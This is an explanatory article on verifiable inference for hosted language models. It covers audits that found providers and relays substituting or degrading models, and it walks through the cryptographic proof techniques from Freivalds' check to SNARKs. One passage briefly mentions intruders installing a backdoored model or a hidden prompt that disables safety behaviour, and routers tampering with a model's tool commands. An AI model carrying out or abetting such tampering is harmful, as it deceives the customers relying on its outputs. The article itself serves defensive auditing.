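# Cryptographic Proofs for Outsourced Machine Learning: From Blockchain Computation to Auditing Hosted Models

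## Why can a customer not tell which model answered?

Verifiable inference is a group of techniques that let the recipient of a machine-learning model's output check which model produced it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, require expensive hardware, and many developers keep theirs private, so most people use them as a hosted service. The customer sends text to the provider through a programming interface (an API), and the provider runs the model on its own machines and sends text back, but nothing in that text shows which model ran. Cryptographers had studied the general problem of how to trust a computation that someone else carried out well before language models existed. Their solution was a short proof, sent with the result, that anyone can check quickly.

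Suppose a clinic pays for a model, M, sends it a question about a patient's medication, and wants to know that the reply came from M. In a proof system, the provider, which ran the computation and holds the evidence, is the prover. The clinic is the verifier, as is any auditor who checks the same evidence on its behalf. The statement is the exact claim to be proved, which here is that the model whose weights match a published commitment gives this reply to this question. The commitment is a short string that fixes the weights so that nobody can change them later. "We always use M" is a promise about the provider's business, not a statement in this sense.

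### What happens when a hosted model runs

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large collection of numbers called weights, which are set in training and stay the same from one request to the next. Software splits the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by matrices of weights and then applies a non-linear function to the results, such as GELU, a smooth curve that flattens negative values towards zero. Without non-linear functions between them, any number of matrix multiplications could be replaced by a single one. Layers also contain attention, which multiplies matrices computed from the text by one another so that the numbers for each token can draw on those for earlier tokens.

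The last layer yields one score, z, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting that the customer or the provider picks. In the limit as T approaches zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At T = 1, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different replies. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. A reply of 250 tokens takes about 250 passes through all the layers.

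Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so any model could in principle have produced any reply, unless the provider cuts off improbable tokens, as many do. The text the clinic receives can make it more likely that M produced the reply than that some other model did, but it cannot prove which one did.

### What a provider or an intruder might change

Every pass uses processor time and memory, and a provider that does less work than it bills for keeps the difference. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists the shortcuts that are common in practice. The provider can route a request to a smaller or older model. It can keep M but quantise the weights, storing each number in eight or four bits instead of the advertised sixteen. It can skip layers, drop the early turns of a long conversation, shorten the hidden reasoning before the visible answer, or return a stored reply to a similar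 earlier question. It can also change the hidden prompt, the instructions it places before the customer's text.

In a price list compiled in September 2026 for *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for gpt-6-sol and 50 cents for gpt-6-luna. Anyone who sells the first but serves the second keeps most of the difference. Some substitutions are more innocent, such as when an overloaded server passes requests to a less busy variant. The clinic is still no better off, since it presumably chose M based on other people's tests of M.

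An intruder with access to the serving system could install a copy of M with a hidden backdoor, or add a hidden prompt that switches off its safety behaviour. Someone between the clinic and the provider could rewrite the reply. Many customers have such an intermediary because they reach models through a router (also known as a gateway or relay), a service that forwards requests to many providers under one account. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the customer's software cannot tell whether the router returned the provider's exact response. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study that found malicious routers in real use that could tamper with the commands a model sends to a customer's tools.

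### How often substitution happens

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin ran an early audit of 31 endpoints from nine companies, reported in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). An endpoint is one model as one provider offers it. Each was offered as one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published, so the auditors had a genuine copy for comparison. In the basic version of the test, they sent 25 prompts to each endpoint and to their own copy, collected about ten replies to each prompt, and compared the replies position by position. If replies from the two sources agree with each other less often than replies from the same source do, the two distributions differ. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the output. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and replies from its version of Llama 3 8B differed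 from those of Meta's weights about as much as replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. A failed test does not identify the cause, because quantisation or a badly implemented setting can shift the distribution just as a different model can.

Gao and colleagues assumed a provider that makes no effort to hide a substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption and attacked the available tests. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's output from that of its own 8-bit copy were about 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing. Asking the model its name worked poorly once a hidden prompt told it to claim another identity. Gao and colleagues' test detected a quantised copy of a large model when the copy answered every request. When it answered only a fifth of them, the detection rate fell to about 5 per cent, the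 false-alarm rate the test allows for an honest endpoint. Log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token, gave the strongest signal, but several providers do not release them.

In 2026, audits turned to resellers, where suspicion is strongest. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to closed models without documenting where requests go, often in countries the official provider does not serve. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They then tested three of them on eight models each with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the replies with a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83 per cent) did not match the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

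Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing examination, through Google's own interface, but about 37 per cent through all three shadow services. Yet the fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. They conjecture that the services ran the right model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. If so, customers got the right model's weights but worse answers, and a check on identity alone would not have detected the problem.

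Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten commercial gateways with 55 reasoning and factual questions, each repeated five times. Their classifier recognised 97.09 per cent of replies from OpenAI's own GPT-5 interface as GPT-5. The figure was 13.09 per cent at one gateway, 34.91 per cent at another, and 97.09 per cent at a third, the same as the official interface. They also ran a scripted 25-turn conversation in which the user states a preference, changes it, and later asks for it back. GPT-4o passed every check through the official interface, but at one gateway it passed the check at turn 24 in only one run out of five. That gateway could have dropped context or used a weaker model. A different gateway billed 62.8 per cent more than its own published prices implied.

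These percentages should be read with caution, because the tests also flag honest services. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ran LLMmap on 16 endpoints that served exactly the model they claimed, and it raised five false alarms. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce seven or eight alarms, close to the eleven in the shadow-API audit. The comparison has its own bias, since Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival tool. Zhang and colleagues had also measured a false-alarm rate of only 3 per cent, on a small testbed of their own. Still, the specific matches, such as GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, seem better evidence than the overall share of endpoints flagged.

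The rival tool tests models with questions about obscure numerical facts that they can barely recall. A model tends to repeat the same answer to such a question, often a wrong one that other models do not give. The tool raised no false alarms on the same 16 endpoints. Across six relay platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. Six of the flagged endpoints were advertised as Claude models, which were among the most expensive in the sample. On one platform, the supposed Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave different answers from the genuine model on 43.8 per cent of questions, compared with 1.3 per cent when the genuine model was asked twice. Fang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause of these differences.

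Providers' versions of the same model can differ even where nobody suspects fraud. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports a live audit that compared pairs of providers offering the same model and flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. The researchers attributed this to quantisation and differences in low-level processor code. Some resellers almost certainly serve something other than what they sell, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many, and detecting a difference reveals little about motive. The 2026 audits also cover only middlemen. They assume the official endpoint is genuine, so they provide no evidence about the companies that make the models.

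### Why running the model again does not settle it

The obvious check is to run M on the same question and compare the answers. The clinic cannot do this for most commercial models, because their weights are secret. Even when the weights are published, the model may be too large for the clinic to run. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than ten data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece can hold. A clinic with that much equipment would have little reason to buy the service.

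Even a customer with the equipment to run the model locally still might not get the same outputs as the service. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several commercial services hosting two small open models, using greedy decoding to remove randomness, and ran the same models locally. The outputs never matched exactly. Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so the order in which a processor adds numbers affects the last digits of the total, and that order varies with the hardware, the software and the other requests in the same batch. The difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost tied it can change which one is chosen, and every later token then follows from a different text.

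When a model samples its output at random, the clinic can't expect its own run to reproduce a long reply exactly. Gao and colleagues mention 250 tokens as a common length for a long reply, and Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows roughly 10 to the power 1,277 different sequences of that length. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for two runs to match. To repeat the provider's run, the clinic would need the weights, the random seed and the hidden prompt, and a provider of a closed model discloses none of them.

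Statistical tests avoid the need for an exact match by collecting many replies. They have become cheap. The test of Miao and colleagues prompts a model 250 times to pick a letter, number or colour, and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents per audit. But it needs a trusted endpoint for comparison. A clinic that buys M from its maker has only the maker's endpoint, and can at best learn that today's service differs from last month's. A dishonest relay may also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real M. Even a correct result applies to the endpoint over some period, whereas the clinic wanted to know about one reply.

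### What a provider could attach

A signed receipt would not help much because, as Song observes, it comes from the party whose conduct is in doubt. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares four stronger kinds of evidence, which differ mainly in whom the clinic has to trust.

- With a statistical fingerprint, a profile of how M typically behaves, the clinic trusts whoever supplies the genuine M for comparison and accepts some rate of error.
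- With re-execution, in which other parties who hold M repeat the computation, the clinic trusts that at least one of them is honest.
- With trusted hardware, a processor that signs a report of which code it ran, the clinic trusts the maker of the chip and the soundness of its design.
- With a cryptographic proof, the clinic trusts neither the provider nor a chip maker, only the mathematical assumptions behind the proof system and the software that checks the proof.

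A proof also lets the clinic detect changes made by a middleman. The statement being proved includes the question and the reply, so if a router changes a single word of the reply, the proof no longer matches and the clinic's check fails.

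## How can a short proof vouch for a long computation?

A proof helps the clinic only if checking it takes far less work than running M. A provider could alter one multiplication among trillions, and a verifier that repeated only some of them would probably miss it. In a proof system, the verifier picks random numbers that the prover could not have foreseen, and these numbers reduce the computation to a few values that depend on every step. If any step is wrong, those values will almost certainly be wrong too. The oldest check of this kind is for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's arithmetic.

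### Checking a product without recomputing it

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published the check in 1977. Suppose the provider has to multiply A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row, and returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The clinic picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and multiplies from the right:

Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)

A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)

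Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

The last two lines agree, as they must if C = AB. If the provider had returned 51 instead of 50, the last entry of Cr would have been 43 + 102 = 145, and the clinic would have rejected the answer.

The check saves no work with matrices this small. With 5,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes three matrix-vector products, or 75 million multiplications.

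An honest provider passes whatever r the clinic picks. This property is called completeness, which means that the verifier accepts a true statement if the prover follows the protocol. Soundness means that, whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier accepts a false statement with only a small probability, called the soundness error. The standard textbook, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023), follows the convention of allowing a soundness error of up to one third in the definition, since repeating a protocol can make the error arbitrarily small. For practical use, Thaler suggests an error below 2⁻¹²⁸.

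The check is sound only if the clinic chooses r after it has received C. A provider that knew r = (1, 2) in advance could return (45, 49) as the second row of C and still pass, because 45 + 98 is also 143.

### Why a wrong answer rarely slips through

The vector (1, 2) has the form (1, r) with r = 2. The false row (43, 51) differs from the true row (43, 50) by (0, 1). Multiplying that difference by (1, r) gives r, so the false row passes only if r = 0. The row (45, 49) differs from the true one by (2, −1), which gives 2 − r, so it passes only if r = 2. For a matrix with n columns, Thaler uses the vector (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹). Multiplying the difference between a false row and the true one by this vector gives a polynomial in r of degree at most n − 1, and the false row passes only if r is a root of that polynomial.

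A non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. So two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, since each such point is a root of their difference. If the verifier picks its point at random from a much larger set, the two polynomials will almost always differ there.

This argument needs a finite set of numbers, so that the verifier can draw from it uniformly, and division must work within that set. The integers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, meet both conditions if one adds and multiplies as usual and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. This is called arithmetic modulo p, and the resulting set is a finite field. Modulo 5, 3 × 2 = 1, so dividing by 3 means multiplying by 2. The modulus must be prime because otherwise a polynomial can have more roots than its degree. Modulo 8, x² − 1 has degree 2 but four roots (1, 3, 5 and 7). Working modulo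 p also keeps every number below p and every result exact, which avoids the floating-point rounding that kept Cai and colleagues from reproducing a provider's output.

Any list of numbers can be written as a polynomial, so this fact gives a general way to compare data. In Thaler's example, which works modulo 11, the lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) differ in one place out of three. Used as coefficients, they give 2 + x + x² and 2 + x, which differ at ten of the eleven possible values of x. Two people who each hold a huge file can check that they match by comparing the files' polynomials at one random point, which requires sending only two numbers. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this fact to polynomials in several variables. Two different ones agree on at most a fraction d/p of all points, where d is the highest total degree of any term.

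### Sumcheck

Freivalds' check requires the clinic to hold C. A language model computes thousands of matrix products to produce one reply, and sending all of them to the clinic would take far more data than the reply itself. The sumcheck protocol lets the prover show that it computed those matrices correctly without sending them.

Take the single entry 19 in the top left corner of C. It is the sum 1 × 5 + 2 × 7, the first row of A times the first column of B. To apply the polynomial trick, write each list as a polynomial in a variable k that equals the first entry at k = 0 and the second at k = 1. The row (1, 2) becomes 1 + k, and the column (5, 7) becomes 5 + 2k. Their product is

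g(k) = (1 + k)(5 + 2k) = 5 + 7k + 2k²

and the claim "this entry is 19" becomes the claim g(0) + g(1) = 19. One round then goes as follows.

1. The prover sends the three coefficients 5, 7 and 2.
2. The verifier checks that the polynomial it received satisfies g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19.
3. The verifier picks a random point, say 3, and computes g(3) = 5 + 21 + 18 = 44 from the coefficients.
4. The verifier computes the same value from the original lists: 1 + 3 = 4, 5 + 6 = 11, and 4 × 11 = 44.

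Suppose the prover claims 20. The true g fails at step 2, so the prover must send another polynomial h of degree at most 2 with h(0) + h(1) = 20, such as 5 + 8k + 2k². At the point 3, h gives 47, but the verifier computes 44 from the lists and rejects. Because h and g are different polynomials of degree at most 2, they agree at no more than two points, and the verifier picks one of those with probability at most 2/p.

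A cheating prover can reach that bound. Modulo 101, the polynomial 32 + 33k + 24k² passes step 2 for the false claim (32 + 89 = 121, which leaves 20), and it agrees with g only at 3 and 5. A prover that sends it succeeds if the verifier chooses either point, a chance of about 2 per cent. Real systems use far larger fields. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a prover for language models, does most of its arithmetic modulo a prime just above 2 billion but draws these random points from a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements built from the integers modulo that prime.

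Longer sums need more variables. If the lists had eight entries, the positions 0 to 7 would take three binary digits, and the polynomial for each list would have one variable per digit. In general the prover wants to establish

H = Σ g(b₁, b₂, …, bᵥ), summed over all 2ᵛ ways of setting each b to 0 or 1

In the first round it sends a polynomial g₁ in one variable, which is what remains of the sum when b₁ stays open and the other variables run through 0 and 1. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H, draws a random r₁, and takes g₁(r₁) as the new claim. That claim again concerns a sum, but over v − 1 variables, so the two parties repeat the step until no variable is left. All that remains for the verifier is to evaluate g once, at the random point (r₁, …, rᵥ). Thaler works through the example g = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, whose eight values add up to 12:

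| Round | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Random point | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8x³ + 2x + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 2 | 69 |
| 2 | 34 + x | 34 + 35 = 69 | 3 | 37 |
| 3 | 16 + 5x | 16 + 21 = 37 | 6 | 46 |

The verifier finishes by computing g(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 itself.

A prover that starts from a false H can succeed only if, in some round, it sends a wrong polynomial that agrees with the right one at the verifier's random point. If g has degree at most d in each variable, the chance of this is at most d/p per round and vd/p over all v rounds. The savings grow quickly with the length of the sum. For a sum of a million products, the prover sends three numbers in each of 20 rounds, or 60 in total, and the chance of accepting a false sum is at most 40/p.

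### From one product to a whole computation

Sumcheck can deal with all the entries of C at once. Let x stand for the row and y for the column, each 0 or 1. The three matrices become

A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k

B(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y

C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

and C(x, y) is the sum of A(x, k)·B(k, y) over k = 0 and k = 1. This identity holds for every x and y in the field, including values that correspond to no row or column. The verifier picks a random pair, say x = 2 and y = 3, where C comes to 100. A matrix with 51 in the last place would have produced 106 there, so one wrong entry changes the value at almost every point.

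The prover must now show that (5 + k)(8 + 2k) adds up to 100 over k = 0 and k = 1, which it does (40 + 60). One round of sumcheck, with the random point k = 4, reduces the claim about C to two claims about its factors, A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16. If an earlier step produced A, the prover does not have to send A. It runs another sumcheck to show that A(2, 4) = 9 follows from that step's inputs, and repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the original input.

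Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a paper they first presented in 2008, built a general protocol from this chaining, which others call GKR after its inventors. It applies to an arithmetic circuit, a computation written as layers of additions and multiplications ("gates"), each of which takes two values from the layer before. Let W₀ be the polynomial for the values in the output layer, W₁ for the layer that feeds it, and so on. The layers are related by

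Wᵢ(z) = Σ [ addᵢ(z, b, c)·(Wᵢ₊₁(b) + Wᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c)·Wᵢ₊₁(b)·Wᵢ₊₁(c) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates b and c in layer i + 1. The function addᵢ equals 1 if gate z adds the values of gates b and c, and 0 otherwise; multᵢ does the same for multiplication. These functions describe the wiring of the circuit and do not depend on the data.

Each layer takes one sumcheck, which starts with a claim about Wᵢ at one random point and ends with claims about Wᵢ₊₁ at two points. The prover and verifier merge the two claims by restricting Wᵢ₊₁ to the line through both points and checking one random point on that line. After the last layer, the verifier has a claim about the input, which it can check itself. For a circuit of 128 layers with 2²³ gates each, or about a billion gates, the prover sends about 21,000 numbers.

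A random point of Wᵢ almost never corresponds to an actual gate. The value there combines the values of all gates in the layer, so altering a single gate changes Wᵢ at almost every point. Thaler warns against confusing this check with re-running one random gate per layer, which would be useless against a provider that altered only one gate.

The verifier saves time only if it can quickly evaluate addᵢ and multᵢ at a random point. This is quick when the wiring follows a regular pattern, as it does in matrix multiplication, and slow otherwise. In the original protocol, the prover's running time grew as a polynomial in the size of the circuit. Later refinements reduced it to a constant multiple of the circuit's size, and for a matrix product, Thaler's protocol adds only work proportional to n² after the prover has found the answer by any method. Models also contain functions such as softmax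 that are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. Lookup arguments, which check values against a fixed table, later eased this problem.

### Committing to weights the verifier never sees

The chain of sumchecks ends in claims about the inputs, which for a language model include weights that the clinic does not have. The weights, along with any intermediate results the prover needs, are part of the witness, the values the prover uses to back the statement. Thaler (2020), writing for the standards group ZKProof, notes that sumcheck alone does not give proofs shorter than the witness, and that there is strong evidence that no interactive proof can. If the prover had to send hundreds of billions of weights with every reply, the proof would no longer be short.

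The published commitment takes the place of the model's weights. It is binding, meaning the prover cannot change the weights afterwards, and in many schemes it is also hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about them.

A simple binding commitment is the Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s. It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits, and for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. To commit to eight weights, the prover hashes them in pairs to get four hashes, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes these to get the root, which is the commitment. To reveal the third weight later, the prover sends that weight, the fourth weight, the hash of the first two and the hash of the last four. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the commitment. To reveal a different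 third weight, the prover would need two inputs with the same hash. The data sent grows slowly with the size of the tree. For 34 billion weights, it covers 35 steps and takes up about 1.1 kilobytes.

A Merkle tree reveals weights one at a time, but a claim such as B(4, 3) = 16 depends on all of them. With a polynomial commitment, the prover can show the value of a committed polynomial, with proof, at any point the verifier chooses. One family of schemes does this by repeatedly folding the list of weights in half. For example, with the weights (3, 1, 4, 1) and the random point (2, 5), folding with 2 replaces each neighbouring pair (a, b) by (1 − 2)a + 2b, which gives (−1, −2). Folding that pair with 5 gives (1 − 5) × −1 + 5 × −2 = −6, the value at (2, 5) of the polynomial that represents the four weights.

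The prover commits to each shorter list with a new Merkle tree, and the verifier opens a few random places to check that each list follows from the one before. In a plain list, these checks would probably miss a single false entry. So the prover first stretches each list with an error-correcting code, treating the entries as the coefficients of a polynomial and computing its values at twice as many points as there are entries. Because a nonzero polynomial has no more roots than its degree, the stretched versions of two lists differ in more than half of their places, even if the original lists differ in only one entry. Solberg's system, which follows a scheme called BaseFold, folds with fresh random numbers and uses a further sumcheck to link the result to the requested point. It opens every column of weights at 153 random places. Other polynomial commitments, based on elliptic curves and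 pairings, can make proofs much shorter, but some of them require a trusted setup.

Freivalds' check and sumcheck are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Once a system uses hash-based commitments, there exist proofs of false claims that would pass verification, and soundness depends on the belief that nobody can find one in a feasible time. Cryptographers call such a system an argument rather than a proof, though even they usually say "proof" for both in conversation.

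The clinic wants to know that the provider has weights matching the commitment. A proof that such weights exist would mean little, because a hash function has far more possible inputs than outputs, and almost any 256-bit string is the hash of some input. A stronger property, knowledge soundness, requires that an efficient algorithm that can run the prover repeatedly could extract the witness from it.

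### Replacing the conversation with a hash

So far the clinic has had to send a random number in every round. This is inconvenient, and a worse problem for auditing is that an interactive proof convinces only the person who sends those numbers. If the clinic later showed its transcript to a regulator, the regulator could not tell whether the clinic and the provider had agreed on the "random" numbers beforehand.

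The Fiat–Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986, lets the prover produce a proof without interacting with a verifier. Wherever the verifier would send a random number, the prover instead uses a hash of the statement and everything it has sent so far. Anyone can recompute the hashes later and run the verifier's checks. In sumcheck, the prover must fix the polynomial for a round before it can learn the point at which the polynomial will be tested, because the hash that gives the point includes that polynomial. If the point depended only on the round number, the prover could look it up first and then build a false polynomial that passes the test there, as with the row (45, 49). Leaving the statement out of the hash creates another vulnerability, which several deployed systems have had.

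A dishonest prover can still cheat offline by changing a message slightly and hashing again until it gets a convenient number. In the toy field of 101 elements, where a false polynomial passes at two points, this would take about 50 attempts. An error probability that is acceptable in a live protocol may therefore be much too large here. Suppose each attempt to cheat succeeds with probability 2⁻⁶⁰. In a live protocol, a billion attempts at one per second would take more than 30 years and almost certainly fail. Offline, the prover needs about 2⁶⁰ hashes. Thaler points out that in 2020 it cost about $45,000 to compute nearly 2⁶⁴ hashes with an older function, SHA-1, on graphics processors. Recommendations for deployed systems are therefore at least 100 or 128 bits, meaning that an attack should take 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps.

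Repeating a protocol to reduce its error can also fail after the transform. A protocol with an error of one third, repeated many times in a row, is safe when run interactively because a cheating prover must get lucky in every repetition on a single try. Offline, the prover can retry the first repetition until it succeeds, then the next, and needs only a few attempts at each. Sumcheck and GKR do not have this weakness. Once a prover has made a false claim in either protocol, it has only a negligible chance in any later round of getting back to a true one, which is enough to make the transform safe in theory.

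The theory treats the hash function as a "random oracle", which returns a fresh random value for every new input. No real function does this, and cryptographers have constructed protocols that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any actual hash function. Those protocols are contrived, and practitioners generally accept the assumption.

This last step lets the provider send a single short message that anyone can check at any time. Such a message is called a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. Solberg's prover uses the transform about a million times in one proof.

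### Keeping the weights secret

A short proof can still leak information about the model's weights. In the example above, the verifier learned that the polynomial for the first column of B equals 11 at the point 3, which is a linear equation in two of the provider's weights. One equation reveals little, but each new proof reveals more. Solberg, whose system does not hide the weights, calculates how long they would stay secret. Each proof opens 153 of about 4 million groups of values per column, chosen at random, and half of the groups are enough to solve for the whole column. A client would have half of them after about 19,000 proofs, so a provider that used this prover for a closed model would in effect publish the model.

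A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. More formally, someone without the witness could have produced messages that look just like the real ones. Thaler illustrates this with a password. Alice publishes the hash of a random password and later wants to prove to Bob that she is the person who published it. If she sent him the password, he could check it against the hash, but he could also impersonate her from then on. A zero-knowledge proof that she knows an input with that hash convinces Bob without letting him impersonate her.

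One common way to add zero knowledge to sumcheck is to hide the true polynomial g behind a random one. The prover commits to a random polynomial s and announces the sum of its values. The verifier replies with a random number c, and the two run sumcheck on g + c·s. The messages now look random, but a false claim about g still fails for nearly every c. The commitment to the weights also needs random padding, so that the verifier learns nothing useful from the positions it opens. A SNARK with zero knowledge is called a zkSNARK.

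Zero knowledge hides only the witness. Anyone who checks the proof, such as an outside auditor, has to see the statement, which in the clinic's case contains the patient's question and the reply.

### Where the ideas came from

Until the 1980s a proof meant a list of steps that a reader checks line by line. The MIT lecture notes *the sum-check protocol* trace the change to Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, who defined interactive proofs and zero knowledge in 1985. László Babai developed a similar kind of proof that year by a different approach. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published sumcheck in 1990. Adi Shamir soon used it to show that a verifier with modest computing power can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The prover in those protocols needed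 exponential time, so nobody could run it in practice.

In 1991, Babai, Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy showed that a verifier can check an ordinary computation by reading a tiny part of its record, if the computer writes the record in a suitably redundant form. But the record was enormous, and someone had to store or send it. Joe Kilian solved this in 1992 by having the prover put the record in a Merkle tree, send only the root, and open the places the verifier asked for. Micali then used a hash to choose the places, which made the argument a single message. Both designs anticipated today's SNARKs.

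In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed a protocol with a realistic prover, one that runs in polynomial time. They called it a "muggle", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. The verifier's work grows nearly in proportion to the length of the input. A server could in principle use the protocol to convince a client that it ran a computation correctly.

In 2010 Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry and Bryan Parno formally defined the outsourcing problem, in which a weak client sends a function's input to an untrusted worker, gets back one message, and checks it with much less effort than computing the function. They had in mind projects such as SETI@home, in which volunteers' computers searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, and some volunteers altered the software to return plausible results without doing the work. Their construction combined encrypted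 circuits with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The client had to prepare each function once in advance, and checking a result required the client's secret key, so an outside auditor could not check it.

The general theory was not yet usable. Thaler estimates that a naive implementation would have taken the prover trillions of years, even for very short computations.

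## What did blockchains add to verifiable computation?

*Pinocchio* (Parno, Howell and colleagues, 2013), by researchers at Microsoft and IBM, presented the first general system in which checking a proof sometimes took less time than running the program. The system was intended for cloud computing. It takes a program written in a subset of C and produces a 288-byte proof, however long the program runs. Anyone can check the proof in about 10 milliseconds when the inputs and outputs are small, but producing it was too slow for cloud customers. Cryptocurrency developers could accept the delay because one proof could replace thousands of repeated computations, and over the following decade they did much of the engineering that made proofs usable.

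### From a program to one claim about polynomials

Pinocchio rewrites a program as a list of small equations, each with one multiplication, and then merges the list into a single claim about polynomials. Take a prover who knows a number x for which x³ + x + 5 = 35 and wants to show this without revealing x. The tutorial risencrypto's *R1CS and QAP*, which adapts a post by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, works through this example with four equations. Three are enough:

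1. x × x = a
2. a × x = b
3. (b + x + 5) × 1 = 35

Cryptographers call these equations constraints, and each has the form L × R = O. Additions need no constraint of their own, because L, R and O may each be a sum. The prover's witness is x = 3, a = 9 and b = 27, which gives these values:

| Constraint | L | R | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 35 | 1 | 35 |

The prover now treats each column as the values of a polynomial at t = 1, 2 and 3:

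L(t) = 10t² − 24t + 17

R(t) = −t² + 3t + 1

O(t) = −5t² + 33t − 19

All three constraints hold exactly when P(t) = L(t)·R(t) − O(t) is zero at 1, 2 and 3. That is the same as saying that P is a multiple of Z(t) = (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), and it is:

P(t) = −10t⁴ + 54t³ − 74t² − 6t + 36 = (−10t − 6)·Z(t)

The quotient, H(t) = −10t − 6, is the prover's evidence. A million constraints would also reduce to one such claim, with higher-degree polynomials. Pinocchio uses this encoding, called a quadratic arithmetic program, which comes from the theoretical work of Gennaro, Gentry and colleagues (2013), *Quadratic Span Programs and Succinct NIZKs*.

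A prover who falsely claims x = 4 can satisfy the first and third constraints with a = 16 and b = 26, but the second then requires 16 × 4 to equal 26. P(2) is 38 instead of 0, so no polynomial H satisfies P = H·Z. A verifier can therefore test the equation at one random point, as in sumcheck. With the honest witness and the point 5, L = 147, R = −9, O = 21, H = −56 and Z = 24, and both sides equal −1,344.

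### A test point that nobody knows

In sumcheck, the verifier draws each test point only after the prover has sent its polynomial. Pinocchio instead fixes one point s before any proof exists and hides it from the prover.

During a setup, someone draws s at random and publishes encodings of its powers: g, gˢ, g^(s²) and so on, where g is a point on an elliptic curve. Encoding a number is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover the number from its encoding. Multiplying two encodings adds the encoded numbers, since gᵃ·gᵇ = gᵃ⁺ᵇ. So the prover can compute the encoding of L(s) = 10s² − 24s + 17 without learning s, by raising g^(s²) to the power 10, gˢ to the power −24 and g to the power 17, then multiplying the results.

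No one can use the encodings of two hidden numbers to compute an encoding of the same kind for their product. But some elliptic curves have a function called a pairing, which takes gᵃ and gᵇ and returns a value that depends on the product ab. That value is a different kind of object and cannot be used in a second pairing. This is enough for the verifier, because the equation L(s)·R(s) − O(s) = H(s)·Z(s) has only one multiplication on each side. The proof consists of the encodings of L(s), R(s), O(s) and H(s), plus four more that prevent the prover from using a different witness in each polynomial.

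To hide the witness, the prover adds a random multiple of Z to each of L, R and O, which randomizes the encodings but leaves P a multiple of Z. Parno and colleagues measured the extra work at 0.1 per cent of proving time.

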